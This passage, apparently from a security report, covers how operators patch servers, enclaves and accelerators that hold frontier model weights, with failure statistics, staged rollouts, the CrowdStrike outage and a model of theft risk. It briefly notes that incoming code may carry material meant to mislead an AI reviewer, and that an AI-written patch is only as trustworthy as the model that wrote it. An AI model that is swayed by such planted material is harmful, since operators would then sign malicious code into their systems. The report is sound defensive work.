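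An attacker who controls a package could try to exploit this exception by presenting a malicious release as a security fix. One of Brockmeier's readers pointed out that anybody can issue a CVE, and another replied that a CVE draws attention an attacker wouldn't want. That is less reassuring now that so many new CVEs appear each month. An attacker may not need a false advisory, because malicious code added to a genuine security release would get through with the real fix.

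Some projects make a broader exception by listing packages that are exempt from the wait. Tanaka and colleagues found such lists in only five projects, and one reason was to get fixes for cryptographic libraries quickly. But the tool accepts every release of those packages immediately, whether or not there is an advisory, which gives an attacker a reason to target them.

The exception can also miss a security fix. If developers publish a fix without an advisory, Dependabot treats it as an ordinary update and delays it for the cooldown period. A library fix published as quietly as Copy Fail's would be held back while attackers studied it.

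When an advisory has been published for a fix, a company could shorten the wait but keep the check. Somebody would compare the new version with the old one and approve it only if the changes matched the advisory. Checking a small fix this way should take much less than three days. If a release combines the fix with months of new features, as vLLM releases often do, it may be quicker to extract the fix and apply it to the old version.

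### Getting updates into an isolated network

The draft SL5 standard puts machines that need direct access to weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. These machines can't download their own updates. The draft has no separate control for patching, because it covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves much else to existing government standards. But its controls on incoming data and authorised software imply a route for a patch:

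1. The operator receives the patch in a staging area that is physically separate from its internal systems.
2. Automated tools screen it for malicious content. They quarantine anything suspicious or unclear, and people review all of the quarantined items or a sample of them.
3. The operator tests the patch and signs it.
4. The patch enters the enclave, where machines run only software on an approved list.

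Screening incoming code for malicious content is the least certain step. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They also warn that the code may contain material designed to mislead an AI model that reviews it.

Anyone who controls the operator's signing key could approve malicious code for the enclave, so the key must be protected as strongly as the weights. The draft refers to NIST's general control on key management but adds no requirements to it. It does require two people to authorise certain sensitive operations, and an operator could include patch signing among them.

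Accelerator firmware needs the manufacturer's signature as well. The accelerator checks the signature with keys built into the hardware and rejects firmware without a valid one, even if an attacker controls the whole server. The draft also requires signatures on all other code that runs on the accelerators, including individual calculation routines. These rules stop an intruder from installing altered firmware, but the operator has to wait for the manufacturer's fix, as it already does with NVIDIA's chips. If the firmware's source isn't public, the operator can check who signed an update but can't easily see what it changes.

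The draft limits network bandwidth only for data leaving an enclave, which prevents terabytes of weights from leaving quickly. A patch of several gigabytes can enter without counting towards the limit, but the error logs engineers need to diagnose a failed update do count.

Because the route takes time, machines in an enclave may get a fix days after the company's other servers. Their isolation makes the delay less dangerous, because an attacker has to get inside the network before using the flaw. But patches are among the few things that regularly enter an enclave from outside, so an attacker who can't reach it over a network has a good reason to try a malicious update instead. Skipping the checks to save a day could remove much of the benefit of isolation. The draft sets no deadline for the process and aims to make this level of protection available by 2028 or 2029.

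### Fixes that the operator writes

An operator doesn't have to wait for a distributor to patch open-source software. The operator's engineers can take the fix from the project's public source, apply it to the version they run and build the package themselves. For Copy Fail, an Ubuntu user could have avoided most of the 4 to 20 days of waiting after disclosure. The 28 days before disclosure would have been much harder to avoid, because the engineers would have had to recognise an unannounced security fix among the other changes to Linux.

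The engineers then have to maintain their own version until the distributor catches up. The fix may depend on other recent changes, and a mistake could leave the flaw partly open, as NVIDIA's first repair of its container toolkit did. For critical components that an organisation develops itself, Thiergart and colleagues advise keeping the source code, build scripts and tests so it can keep maintaining them. An operator that prepares the same materials for its kernel and inference server before an emergency can produce a fix much faster.

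AI systems can write some of these fixes. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 (about 80 per cent). Models have improved greatly since then, so the rate is probably higher now. But planted flaws may be easier to repair than a fault in an accelerator driver, and the contest figure doesn't show how often a patch would have disrupted a busy cluster.

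Checking an AI-written patch is also harder than checking an AI-written exploit, because an attacker knows the exploit works once it gives root access, while a defender has to confirm that the patch blocks every way of reaching the flaw and breaks nothing else. Testing can establish part of this.

A company also has to consider whether it trusts the model that wrote the patch. Outside the enclaves, the SL5 draft lets models run experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code. Inside them, it bans interactive coding and requires all code to be tested and signed first. An AI-written fix for a weight host would therefore have to go through the same testing and signing as a vendor's patch, although the company would not have to wait for the vendor to write it.

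## Testing a patch before it reaches production

Even a genuine patch from a trusted supplier can crash the machine or fail to fix the flaw. Operators test for both problems, but attackers can keep exploiting the flaw during testing. The acceptable delay depends partly on how often patches have either problem.

### How often security patches fail

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. Of these vulnerabilities, 440 had needed more than one change, with the changes spread over more than a day. In a random sample of 50 of the 440, Li and Paxson judged that the first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17, with four cases counted in both groups. Scaled up to all the security fixes, these counts put the share of incomplete fixes at about 7 per cent and the share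 of harmful ones at about 5 per cent. The sample was small, so the true share of incomplete fixes could easily be anywhere from 5 to 9 per cent. The typical incomplete fix took half a year to put right, and the typical harmful one took a month.

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) reports lower rates. Among 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches, Qi and colleagues counted 641 with an incomplete fix (2.6 per cent) and 119 with a fix that introduced a bug (0.5 per cent). They included only patches listed in NVD, whose staff seldom go back to add a later repair, so the lower rates don't show that developers have improved. Li and Paxson also searched each project's own history, which nearly doubled the number of vulnerabilities with several patches.

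*Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) measures how often Linux security fixes need repair, using a tag with which kernel developers identify the earlier change they are repairing. Each security fix needed an average of 0.060 follow-up fixes within 180 days and 0.089 within two years. The risk from one fix is small, but a kernel update can contain hundreds. At the 180-day rate, an update with 100 security fixes would need about six repairs within six months, though some would be in parts of Linux that a given server doesn't use.

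Larger fixes are riskier. Among kernel fixes of all kinds, those that changed one or two lines needed an average of 0.023 follow-ups each within two years, while those that changed 81 to 160 lines needed 0.351. Only about a third of all follow-ups within two years came in the first 30 days, so an operator who waited a month for others to find the faults would avoid only a minority of them.

Operators can rely less on testing by Linux developers than they could a year ago. Beale found that the number of fixes to older kernel code tripled between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while the share with a recorded test fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Early follow-ups have also become rarer, perhaps because AI-assisted fixes are better or because developers are too busy with old bugs to recheck new fixes. Beale expects data from 2027 to help settle this. Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches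 show hackers where to look next* that, across software more widely, a growing share of security fixes turn out to be incomplete or possible to bypass.

None of these studies covers NVIDIA's closed firmware or measures failures on an AI cluster.

### What a patch can break on an AI cluster

A new accelerator driver may be incompatible with the libraries in some containers, so some jobs can fail to start while others run normally. Operators therefore have to test each combination of driver and library they use.

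Communication between accelerators is harder to test. A large training job splits its work across many servers, which exchange results at every step and wait for the slowest one. If a new driver or network-card firmware slows one server, it slows the whole job. A test on one server would miss this, because the fault appears only when servers exchange data.

Some fixes also slow every system they are applied to. RAND cites BREACH, a flaw in the way websites combine compression with encryption. It went without a comprehensive patch for years, partly because fixing it made systems much less efficient. On a fleet of 2,000 inference servers, a fix that cuts throughput by 5 per cent reduces capacity as much as losing 100 servers.

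An update can change a model's numerical results without an error message. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum matters. In the common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Adding eight ones to it individually changes nothing, but adding the ones together first gives 100,000,008. A new library may add numbers in a different order, so a test that requires identical results can fail even when nothing is wrong. Engineers can instead run the old version several times, measure how much its results vary, and check whether the new version stays within that range. For training, they can continue from the same checkpoint under both versions and compare the model's error over several hundred steps.

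Changes to security settings are easy to miss because the machine usually still runs normally. A firmware update, for example, might restore factory defaults and switch remote login back on. At SL3, RAND calls for a read-only reference copy, or "gold image", of all software relevant to the weights' security, and for frequent comparisons between it and the machines in use. A mismatch may point to an intruder or a mistake, and RAND calls for correcting it in either case. Before a planned patch, the operator can prepare a new reference copy, then treat any unplanned difference as a reason to stop.

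### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed millions of Windows machines worldwide, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. The outage took down a system used by more than half of the UK's GP practices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

The CrowdStrike update contained new rules for recognising attacks, which the company classed as configuration data. But the program that read the rules ran in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine.

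CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 input fields, for which the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every rule of that type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value there, the program tried to read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

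CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but every rule in its automated tests accepted any value in the 21st field. Its checking tool assumed that the program would supply 21 values. The rule type had also passed a stress test, and CrowdStrike had released several earlier rules of the same type without problems.

CrowdStrike did not release such rules in stages. An affected machine crashed the next time Windows notified the program of a certain kind of communication between programs. This happens often on a working computer, so a few test machines would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release. It has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive new rules. CrowdStrike (2024) also promised rollback tests and fault injection, in which engineers cause errors on purpose to see how the software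 responds.

An AI company has reason to stage every automatic update to the systems that host its model weights, including updates to malware-detection rules and settings files, which are not usually called patches.

### Releasing a patch in stages

A staged release starts on machines that no user depends on. These machines can run a public model, or random numbers in place of real weights, because a test cluster with the real weights would be another system to protect. Automated tests check that each machine starts, that a job can run across several servers, and that speed, numerical results and security settings are as expected.

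The patch then goes to the canary, a small group of machines doing real work. The canary needs at least one server of every type in the fleet, and enough connected servers to run a real distributed job. The operator leaves the patch there for a set period, the soak time, and compares the canary with similar unpatched machines. Without that comparison, engineers may mistake ordinary hardware failures for faults in the patch, or the reverse.

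If the canary stays healthy, the patch goes to successively larger groups, called rings, perhaps 1 per cent of the fleet, then 10, then 50, then the rest. The company sets a halt rule beforehand, for example to stop the release if any server fails to restart, if a security setting changes unexpectedly, or if throughput falls by more than 2 per cent.

### How many canaries are enough

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of machines and always appears on those machines during the soak time. If the operator picks *n* canaries at random, each has a probability of 1 − *p* of being unaffected. The probability that all of them are unaffected is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of catching the fault is:

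1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of machines affected | Canaries needed for a 95% chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One canary would have been enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, which could crash nearly any Windows machine that received the update. Catching rarer faults takes far more canaries. With eight accelerators per server, 299 canary servers contain 2,392 accelerators, a lot of equipment to risk on an untested patch.

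Releasing a patch to progressively larger groups of servers, or rings, makes up for a small first ring (the canary). In a fleet of 2,000 servers, a first ring of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects 1 per cent of machines. By the time 200 servers have the patch, the chance is 87 per cent, and on average only two servers are affected. An immediate release to the whole fleet would affect about 20.

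A fault that the canary group will probably miss can still disrupt a large job. If a fault affects one server in 1,000, a canary group of 50 servers has a 5 per cent chance of catching it. But a training job that uses 1,000 servers has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one affected server, and a single affected server may stop the whole job.

The formula also assumes that the fault appears during the soak time. Suppose a patch makes each server crash at random, about once per 1,000 hours of running. Twenty canaries watched for a day provide 480 hours and a 38 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash. The full fleet of 2,000 would have about two crashes an hour. More canaries would help here, but not with faults that build up over time. A program that slowly uses up memory and fails on the tenth day will pass a nine-day test on any number of machines.

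Other faults appear only at scale, for example when thousands of restarted servers all try to read from the same storage system. A small canary can't create that load, so operators have to keep monitoring after the last ring has the patch and be able to undo the release.

### Undoing a patch

Rolling back to the previous version also restores the vulnerability that the patch fixed. The operator needs a compensating control ready before the release starts, or it will have to choose between a broken cluster and a vulnerable one. If the patch causes only a minor problem, it may be safer to keep the patch and fix the problem.

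An update program that blocks older versions for security will also block legitimate rollbacks. One solution is to let two people approve a rollback to one named version, with the approval expiring after a few days. Some firmware can't be rolled back at all, which is a reason to give its updates a longer soak time.

A machine that can't start may be unable to download a correction. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup, and it took until 29 July to bring about 99 per cent of its Windows installations back online. Operators can keep the previous system on a separate disk partition and set the server to return to it automatically if the new one doesn't start properly. They also need to test the rollback, including whether the old version can read a checkpoint that the new version saved.

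### Checking that the flaw is closed

None of the tests described so far would have caught NVIDIA's incomplete fix for its container toolkit, because the patched toolkit worked normally. More recently, Zyxel had to issue another fix for a flaw in its GS1900 network switches after researchers showed that an earlier patch did not block the exploit (The Hacker News, *Zyxel GS1900 Patch Fails to Block Zero-Day Exploit Allowing Root Command Execution*, 2026).

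To test whether a patch fixes a flaw, engineers first run the exploit on an unpatched machine, where it should work, and then on a patched one, where it should fail. If it fails on the unpatched machine, the test is faulty, and a failure on the patched machine does not show that the patch works. The unpatched machine should be isolated and hold no weights or working passwords.

Engineers then need to test the patch against variations of the attack. MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws* (2021) describes Microsoft fixes that attackers could get past by changing a line or two of their code. Qi and colleagues describe a similar gap in the fix for a 2012 Linux flaw. Developers added a check that rejected any count above a maximum, but the program stored the count in a form that allowed negative numbers, so a very large value could become negative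 and pass. The complete fix came 18 days later. A test with one moderately oversized value could have missed the gap, but values at the extremes of the range would probably have exposed it.

Other useful variations include different ways to reach the same code and the optional features the operator has switched on. AI agents like Shehada and Qian's could reduce the work this testing takes, but if an agent fails to get past a patch, someone else might still succeed.

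Operators who copy fixes into an older version also have to check that none are missing. Qi and colleagues found 30 vulnerabilities that each needed separate patches at different places in the same version of a program, and installing only some of those patches leaves part of the flaw open. After installation, operators have to test the live system, because it may still be using the old kernel or a bundled copy of a faulty library.

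Each test is worth keeping and rerunning on later releases. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for zero-days, studied 18 that attackers used in the first half of 2022. It concluded that more thorough patches and repeated tests of this kind could have prevented at least half of them, according to TechRadar's *Lazy software fixes are creating even more problems for security teams* (2022).

### Two reviewers and a day's wait

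At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, with no way to bypass their approval. At SL4, it also requires at least 24 hours between proposing and submitting a change to weight-interface code, the software through which people and programs use the weights.

An attacker who controlled several employees' devices could use one to propose a malicious change and another to approve it, all in one night. Waiting a day before the change takes effect gives other employees time to notice and block it.

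Human approval can delay a patch, which is risky when attackers can build an exploit within a day. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) lists manual steps in urgent work among the weaknesses of poorly defended companies. But engineers can use the 24 hours to test the patch on machines without real weights, so the approval rule adds little delay if those tests take most of a day.

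RAND's 24-hour rule doesn't obviously cover a kernel update from a Linux distributor. For such urgent patches, a company could shorten the tests but keep both reviewers. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Ordinary patch | Urgent patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without real weights | 1 day | 2 hours, starting with the flaw itself and the security settings |
| Approval | Two reviewers during working hours | Two reviewers on call |
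| Canary | 2 days | 2 hours, with every server type included |
| Wider rings | 10 days | 12 hours |

The urgent route takes about 16 hours plus review time. It will miss most faults that take days to appear, so the company has to monitor the fleet more closely afterwards. Neither reviewer should have prepared the patch, and each should use their own device to check its source and the test results. Someone other than the person requesting the patch should decide whether it is urgent, because an attacker with a stolen account would want to declare an emergency.

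For the same reason, an emergency exception would make the 24-hour rule less effective against an attacker with several stolen accounts. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in weight-interface code, the company can switch off the affected feature or take that interface offline until the 24 hours are over.

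## Installing patches without halting training or service

Most patches on a weight host take effect only after a restart, and how much the restart disrupts depends on what the machine is doing. An inference service runs many copies (replicas) of the same model, and any replica can answer a request, so operators can take a few out of service while the rest keep running. In a large training job, restarting one machine stops all the others.

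Operators have four main ways to limit the interruption:

| Method | What it can patch | What it can't patch | On accelerator machines today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling replacement | Every layer, including firmware | – | Routine for inference |
| Checkpoint and restart | Every layer, including firmware | – | Routine for training |
| Live kernel patching | Many kernel flaws | Firmware, the accelerator driver, ordinary programs | Works for the kernel only |
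| Live migration | The physical host beneath a virtual machine | Anything inside the virtual machine | Mostly research systems |

### Replacing inference servers in turn

Once the canaries have run a patch without trouble, the operator repeats the same steps for each batch of servers:

1. The load balancer, which distributes requests, stops sending new ones to the batch.
2. The servers finish the requests they already have. Moving work off a machine in this way is known as draining.
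3. The operator installs the patch and restarts whatever needs restarting.
4. The servers load the weights again and answer some test requests.
5. The load balancer sends them users' requests again, and the next batch begins.

If the model is too large for one server, each batch of servers taken offline for patching has to consist of whole replicas, because a replica can't serve requests when any of its servers is down.

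The method costs spare capacity. As an illustration, suppose an operator has 1,000 servers and drains 2 per cent of them at a time. That makes 50 batches of 20 servers, and at 30 minutes a batch the fleet is finished in 25 hours. The time depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Share drained at once | At 30 minutes a batch | At 3 hours a batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 hours | 12.5 days |
| 2% | 25 hours | 6.25 days |
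| 10% | 5 hours | 30 hours |
| 20% | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |

An operator with little spare capacity can take days to install a patch that it has already tested and approved, while one that can drain a fifth of its servers at night can finish before morning.

Meta (2024) describes using "maintenance trains" to upgrade its AI clusters for both training and inference. Each train takes a small share of servers out of production, installs all pending upgrades, and moves on to the next group until it has covered the whole fleet within a guaranteed time. Meta did not disclose the share or the time. Taking out more servers at once leaves more capacity idle, but taking out fewer interrupts large training jobs more often, so Meta's AI teams helped choose the number. A train stops automatically if too many servers are already out of service, and Meta can run emergency trains for urgent changes.

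Meta runs the same container, including the CUDA library, on all the servers in a job, but lets their lower layers differ for a short time while an upgrade spreads. Restarting a container is easy, but lower layers often take hours to install or need a reboot, so the right-hand column of the table may be more realistic for drivers and firmware.

### Stopping and restarting a training job

*AIReSim* (2026) describes the standard way to recover from a training failure. When one process fails, a replacement on another server loads the last checkpoint, and the whole job restarts from there.

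To patch a training cluster, the operator can save a checkpoint, stop the job, install the patches and restart from the checkpoint. This loses almost no work, whereas an unexpected failure loses everything since the last checkpoint, which is half an hour of work on average if the job saves one every hour. A checkpoint normally holds the model's weights and the job's progress but not the software, so the operator can change any layer of the software stack before restarting.

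The restart itself takes several minutes, even with nothing to patch. Lao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *TrainMover*, give averages for jobs on 8,192 accelerators at one of the largest cloud providers:

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Stop the job and clean up | 0.52 |
| Find and prepare replacement machines | 1.50 |
| Load the checkpoint | 1.56 |
| Set up communication between accelerators | 1.09 |
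| Warm up the software | 1.80 |
| Total | 6.47 |

Faster storage may not shorten checkpoint loading much. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that, on a cluster of 504 recent NVIDIA accelerators, loading a checkpoint used on average only 21.5 per cent of the storage system's maximum read speed, while requests queued before reaching it.

Spare machines help more, because the operator can patch them while the job is still running. When the job next stops, the operator swaps them in for some of the unpatched machines, then patches those and uses them as the next set of spares. Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba keeps 6 per cent of its accelerators in reserve, and that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators in a cluster of 24,000.

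Lao and colleagues also built a system that replaces machines with spares, doing most of the work while training continues. Before planned maintenance, each spare prepares its network connections and runs a complete training step to warm up its software, using recorded data in place of messages from other machines. The job pauses only while the spare copies the latest state from the machine it is replacing. In tests with 1,024 accelerators, the pause was about 20 seconds, but the results for much larger clusters are projections.

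Another kind of checkpoint saves a running program without requiring any checkpointing code in the program itself. *CRIUgpu* (2025) explains how this works with NVIDIA's chips. The tool blocks the program's calls to the accelerator, copies the accelerator's memory into host memory, and then saves the whole program in the usual way. The operator can then reboot into a new kernel and resume the program where it stopped.

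Restoring a program from a snapshot has drawbacks as a way to patch it. The snapshot contains the program's old code, so restoring an inference server brings back any flaw in that code. It also contains any weights the program had loaded, which makes it one more copy to protect. *Foundry* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's own snapshot implementation doesn't support memory shared between processes, so it can't be used directly for a model spread over several accelerators, as frontier models are.

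### What a stop costs

If a training cluster stops for an hour every week to install patches, it loses about 0.6 per cent of its time. With 16,384 accelerators at $3 an hour each, each stop would cost about $49,000, or about $2.6 million a year. The $3 price is a rough guess, and Amazon's public prices, which Lao and colleagues use, come to $3.75 an hour.

| Length of stop | Cost of one stop | Time lost if weekly | Time lost if daily |
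|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | $270 | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| 6.5 minutes | $5,300 | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| 1 hour | $49,000 | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| 4 hours | $197,000 | 2.4% | 17% |
| 12 hours | $590,000 | 7.1% | 50% |

How much patching downtime matters depends on how much time the cluster loses anyway. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, mostly due to hardware. The other 47 were planned and included firmware upgrades and changes to settings and datasets. Training was still productive more than 90 per cent of the time.

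The same paper reports at least one interruption a day from automated maintenance, such as firmware and kernel upgrades, which is slightly more than 47 in 54 days. Part of the difference may be that the paper counts unplanned maintenance on single machines among the unexpected failures. Either way, Meta updated kernels and firmware during one of the largest training runs of its time, and failures interrupted the run far more often than the updates did.

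Recovery from failures has improved a great deal. Dealing with failures took up 56 per cent of the training time for Meta's OPT-175B, according to research cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance has since kept 9,600 accelerators productive for 97 per cent of a three-month period.

Failures are still frequent. *SIGMA* (2025) covers jobs on 1,440 to 2,048 accelerators of a new type. The longest run without a failure was 24 hours in March 2025 and 80 hours in July. That cluster is fairly small, and failures are more frequent in larger ones. If each network link in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators fails once in five years on average, some link will fail about every 26 minutes, which matches an estimate in *MCCL* (2026) of less than half an hour.

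A company training at this scale has already had to make restarts quick and automatic, so a weekly one-hour stop for patching would hardly slow its training. A weekly 12-hour stop would be a burden, since it could take up nearly as much time as all the problems during the Llama 3 run. Protecting a training run is therefore a weak reason to delay a patch unless the patch takes many hours to install or is likely to break something.

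Failures also give operators a chance to patch without extra stops. In a cluster of 2,048 servers with eight accelerators each and a spare pool of 6 per cent, or 123 servers, an operator who swaps in 123 patched spares at every interruption can cover the whole cluster in 17 swaps. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions, that takes about two days. The operator has to patch each group of removed servers within three hours, and real failures will use up some of the spares, so four days may be more realistic. Patched and unpatched servers also have to work together during the rollout. Meta allows this for most lower-level components, but not always for drivers, because of their ties to CUDA.

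### Patching a kernel while it runs

Live patching fixes some kernel flaws without a restart. The Linux distributor builds a small module with corrected versions of the faulty functions. The running kernel loads the module and redirects calls from the old functions to the new ones, and a training job can continue throughout.

AWS provides live kernel patches for its own version of Linux only on a "best-effort basis", according to its guide *Kernel Live Patching on AL2023*. Some important or critical flaws never get a live patch, and Red Hat's *Applying patches with kernel live patching* contains a similar warning. A fix that changes how the kernel arranges its data is especially difficult to apply live, because the running kernel's memory is full of data in the old arrangement.

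AWS supplies live patches for each kernel version for up to three months, so every server still has to restart about once a quarter. Between restarts, live patches can fix some flaws that would otherwise stay open. This would have been useful in the spring and early summer of 2026, when a serious Linux flaw became public about every eight days.

A live-patched kernel keeps its old version number until the next restart, so a scanner that checks only the version will report a flaw that has already been fixed. Some intrusion detectors depend on eBPF, a way of running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, so they don't work while AWS is applying a live patch. A restart clears malicious code that exists only in memory, but a live patch leaves it running.

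The accelerator driver is a bigger gap in live patching. NVIDIA supplies its driver separately from the distributor's kernel, so the distributor's live patches don't cover it, and replacing it normally stops every job on the accelerators. Live patches don't cover firmware either. For ordinary programs, which include inference servers, *The Case for DBMS Live Patching [Extended Version]* (2024) calls live patching "still underdeveloped".

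Linux developers are working on a way to replace the entire kernel without losing what is in memory. In Tatashin's *Live Update Orchestrator*, a running service first marks the memory and devices to be kept. The old kernel records where they are and starts the new kernel directly, without the usual firmware startup. The service then reclaims its memory from the new kernel. If a step fails before the switch, the machine undoes the preparations and continues on the old kernel.

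An inference server could in principle keep its weights in host memory this way instead of reading them from storage again. The orchestrator arrived in Linux 6.19, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference, an annual meeting of Linux developers. Keeping accelerators running through the switch is harder, and a roadmap in the conference's *Supporting Live Update in VFIO* (2025) listed no code yet for keeping a device fully running during an update.

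By July 2026, Matlack (2026), in *[PATCH v7 00/12] PCI*, had proposed code that lets a device keep reading and writing the server's memory during the switch. The code defers support for direct transfers between devices, which accelerators in the same server rely on. For now the orchestrator is mainly useful on servers without accelerators, including some of the machines that control a cluster. The orchestrator also skips the firmware startup, so firmware updates that need a full restart still have to wait for one.

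### Machines that a cloud provider maintains

Cloud providers use live migration to patch a physical host without stopping the virtual machines on it. The provider copies a virtual machine's memory to another host while the machine keeps running, then copies whatever has changed in the meantime. The virtual machine pauses briefly while the remainder is transferred, then continues on the new host, and the provider can patch the old one. The customer's kernel and programs move across unchanged, so any flaws in them remain.

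Accelerators make it harder to patch a host without stopping its jobs, because part of a job's state is in their memory. Google Cloud can't live migrate virtual machines with GPUs (the most common accelerators), so it has to stop them when it maintains the host. This typically happens every two weeks, and customers get an hour's notice.

Google Cloud's largest machines have a different schedule, with at least 90 days between scheduled maintenance events and 90 days' notice, according to *Manage host events across compute instances*. This suits long training runs, but a flaw in the host could stay unpatched for months if Google waited for the next scheduled event. Google also carries out emergency maintenance at shorter notice, but the reasons it lists are all hardware faults, so customers can't tell from them how quickly it would patch a hypervisor. Customers can shorten part of the delay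 by starting scheduled maintenance early.

*Green Distributed AI Training* (2025) lists a research system that pauses a model for less than a second while saving its state and another that moves inference work between servers with almost no interruption. Copying the data now takes the most time, at least between distant sites. A company that rents accelerators can't count on its provider having such a system, so it should plan for interruptions.

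### The last unpatched machine

In 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. It alerted its staff and finished patching within days, but missed one old application. Murphy and Stone recount that attackers began exploiting that application two months later and that Equifax took 76 days to notice. The attackers copied records on about 148 million Americans.

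The average time to patch can hide an overlooked server. In the 25-hour rollout described earlier, servers receive the patch after about 13 hours on average. If one server is overlooked for 90 days, the average rises to only 15 hours, but throughout those 90 days an intruder on the internal network can find the vulnerable server by trying one after another. On an inference fleet, every replica has a full copy of the weights. A training server may have only part of the model in memory, but it can usually read the checkpoints, which contain all of it.

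Murphy and Stone urge organisations to set a target time for installing critical patches on "100% of affected machines" and to measure how close they get. A target of 95 per cent would allow 50 servers in a fleet of 1,000 to go unpatched. Murphy and Stone wrote for companies with weak security, but the argument is even stronger for systems that host model weights.

The last few machines are usually the hardest to patch, partly because some are away for repair when the rollout reaches them. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month. At those rates, 1,000 servers could have 20 to 50 breakdowns a month, many of them needing the vendor. A repaired server may come back with the software it had when it left. Meta's scheduling system can keep such machines out of service until they have every required upgrade.

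Other machines are patched late because someone requested a delay. Meta lets AI services avoid maintenance trains where possible, which makes sense for a job that is about to finish. For security patches, such an exemption needs an end date, or the machines used for the longest training runs will have the oldest kernels. If a machine still can't take the patch by the deadline, the operator can cut off its access to the weights, so that it no longer counts as a weight host under the patching target.

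Murphy and Stone acknowledge that careless rollouts cause downtime. They advise companies to work out which safeguards are essential and which are only bureaucratic habit.

### When security outranks availability

At SL5, RAND wants security "strongly prioritized over availability". In its example, engineers may not connect an outside device to an isolated network to diagnose a serious fault in a production system, even if the service stays down longer. RAND doesn't apply the rule to patching, but a natural extension is that a company would stop a weight host to patch a flaw that attackers can use, whatever the host is doing.

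There is a reasonable case against applying this everywhere. RAND notes that the common uses of frontier models need high availability online. Customers build their own services on these models and may have no substitute when one goes down. A rushed patch can also cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's customers found. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

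Training clusters can follow the rule with little disruption. Stopping for an hour or two delays a model slightly and interrupts no customers, and these clusters often hold the newest models, which a thief would most want. Research machines are similar. Patching conflicts with service mainly in inference, but even there the operator seldom has to stop the whole service to patch quickly. It can drain 20 per cent of its servers at a time instead of 2 per cent and accept slower answers for a few hours. If no patch exists, the operator can consider taking the whole service offline.

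Faster machine replacement further reduces the conflict between patching and keeping a service running. When one accelerator in a multi-accelerator inference system fails, a standard restart causes a complete outage of at least 47 seconds. The prototype in *Concordia* (2026) replaces the accelerator in about 1.5 seconds and keeps part of the service running. A company that can replace machines this easily has less reason to delay a patch, so spending on spare servers and fast restarts also improves its security.

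## How much faster patching lowers the risk of theft

Installing patches sooner lowers the risk that someone steals the weights, but how much depends on when attackers get a working exploit. A company that patches quickly enough is never exposed if attackers get the exploit after the patch comes out. If they already have it by then, every company is exposed for some days, and faster patching only reduces the number of days.

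### Counting exposed days

For each flaw *i*, let *I_i* be the day the last affected machine receives the patch and *E_i* the first day attackers have a working exploit. The exposure window in days, *W_i*, is:

*W_i* = max(0, *I_i* − *E_i*)

The "max" sets the window to zero when the patch arrives first. Let *r* be the attack rate, meaning the average number of successful break-ins per flaw per exposed day, and let Σ*W_i* be the sum of all the windows in a year. The chance of at least one break-in that year is:

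1 − exp(−*r* × Σ*W_i*)

The exponential function, exp, appears because the chance of getting through one exposed day safely is about 1 − *r*. The chance of getting through *N* such days safely is therefore about (1 − *r*)^*N*, which is very close to exp(−*rN*).

Suppose a company faces 12 flaws a year that attackers exploit and could use to reach its weights, and that *r* is 0.001. Both numbers are invented. If exploits appear five days after a patch's release and the company installs the patch 21 days after release, each flaw leaves a 16-day window for attack. The 12 windows add up to 192 days, and the chance of a break-in during the year is 1 − exp(−0.192), or 17.5 per cent.

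| Patch installed | Exploit 5 days after the patch | Exploit 7 days before the patch |
|---|---|---|
| After 21 days | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| After 7 days | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| After 2 days | 0% | 10.2% |
| On the day of release | 0% | 8.1% |

The delays of 21 and 7 days resemble deadlines in published security policies, and the attackers' seven-day lead in the last column is Google's average for 2025. With that lead, the company is exposed for 84 days a year before any patch exists. Installing patches faster can't remove those days, which alone give a risk of 8.1 per cent.

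Faster patching still shortens the exposure after a patch is released. Patching after 7 days instead of 21 saves 168 exposed days a year, whether attackers had the exploit one week before the patch or ten. Earlier exploitation raises the total risk, but it doesn't change the number of days saved if attackers already have the exploit when the patch is released.

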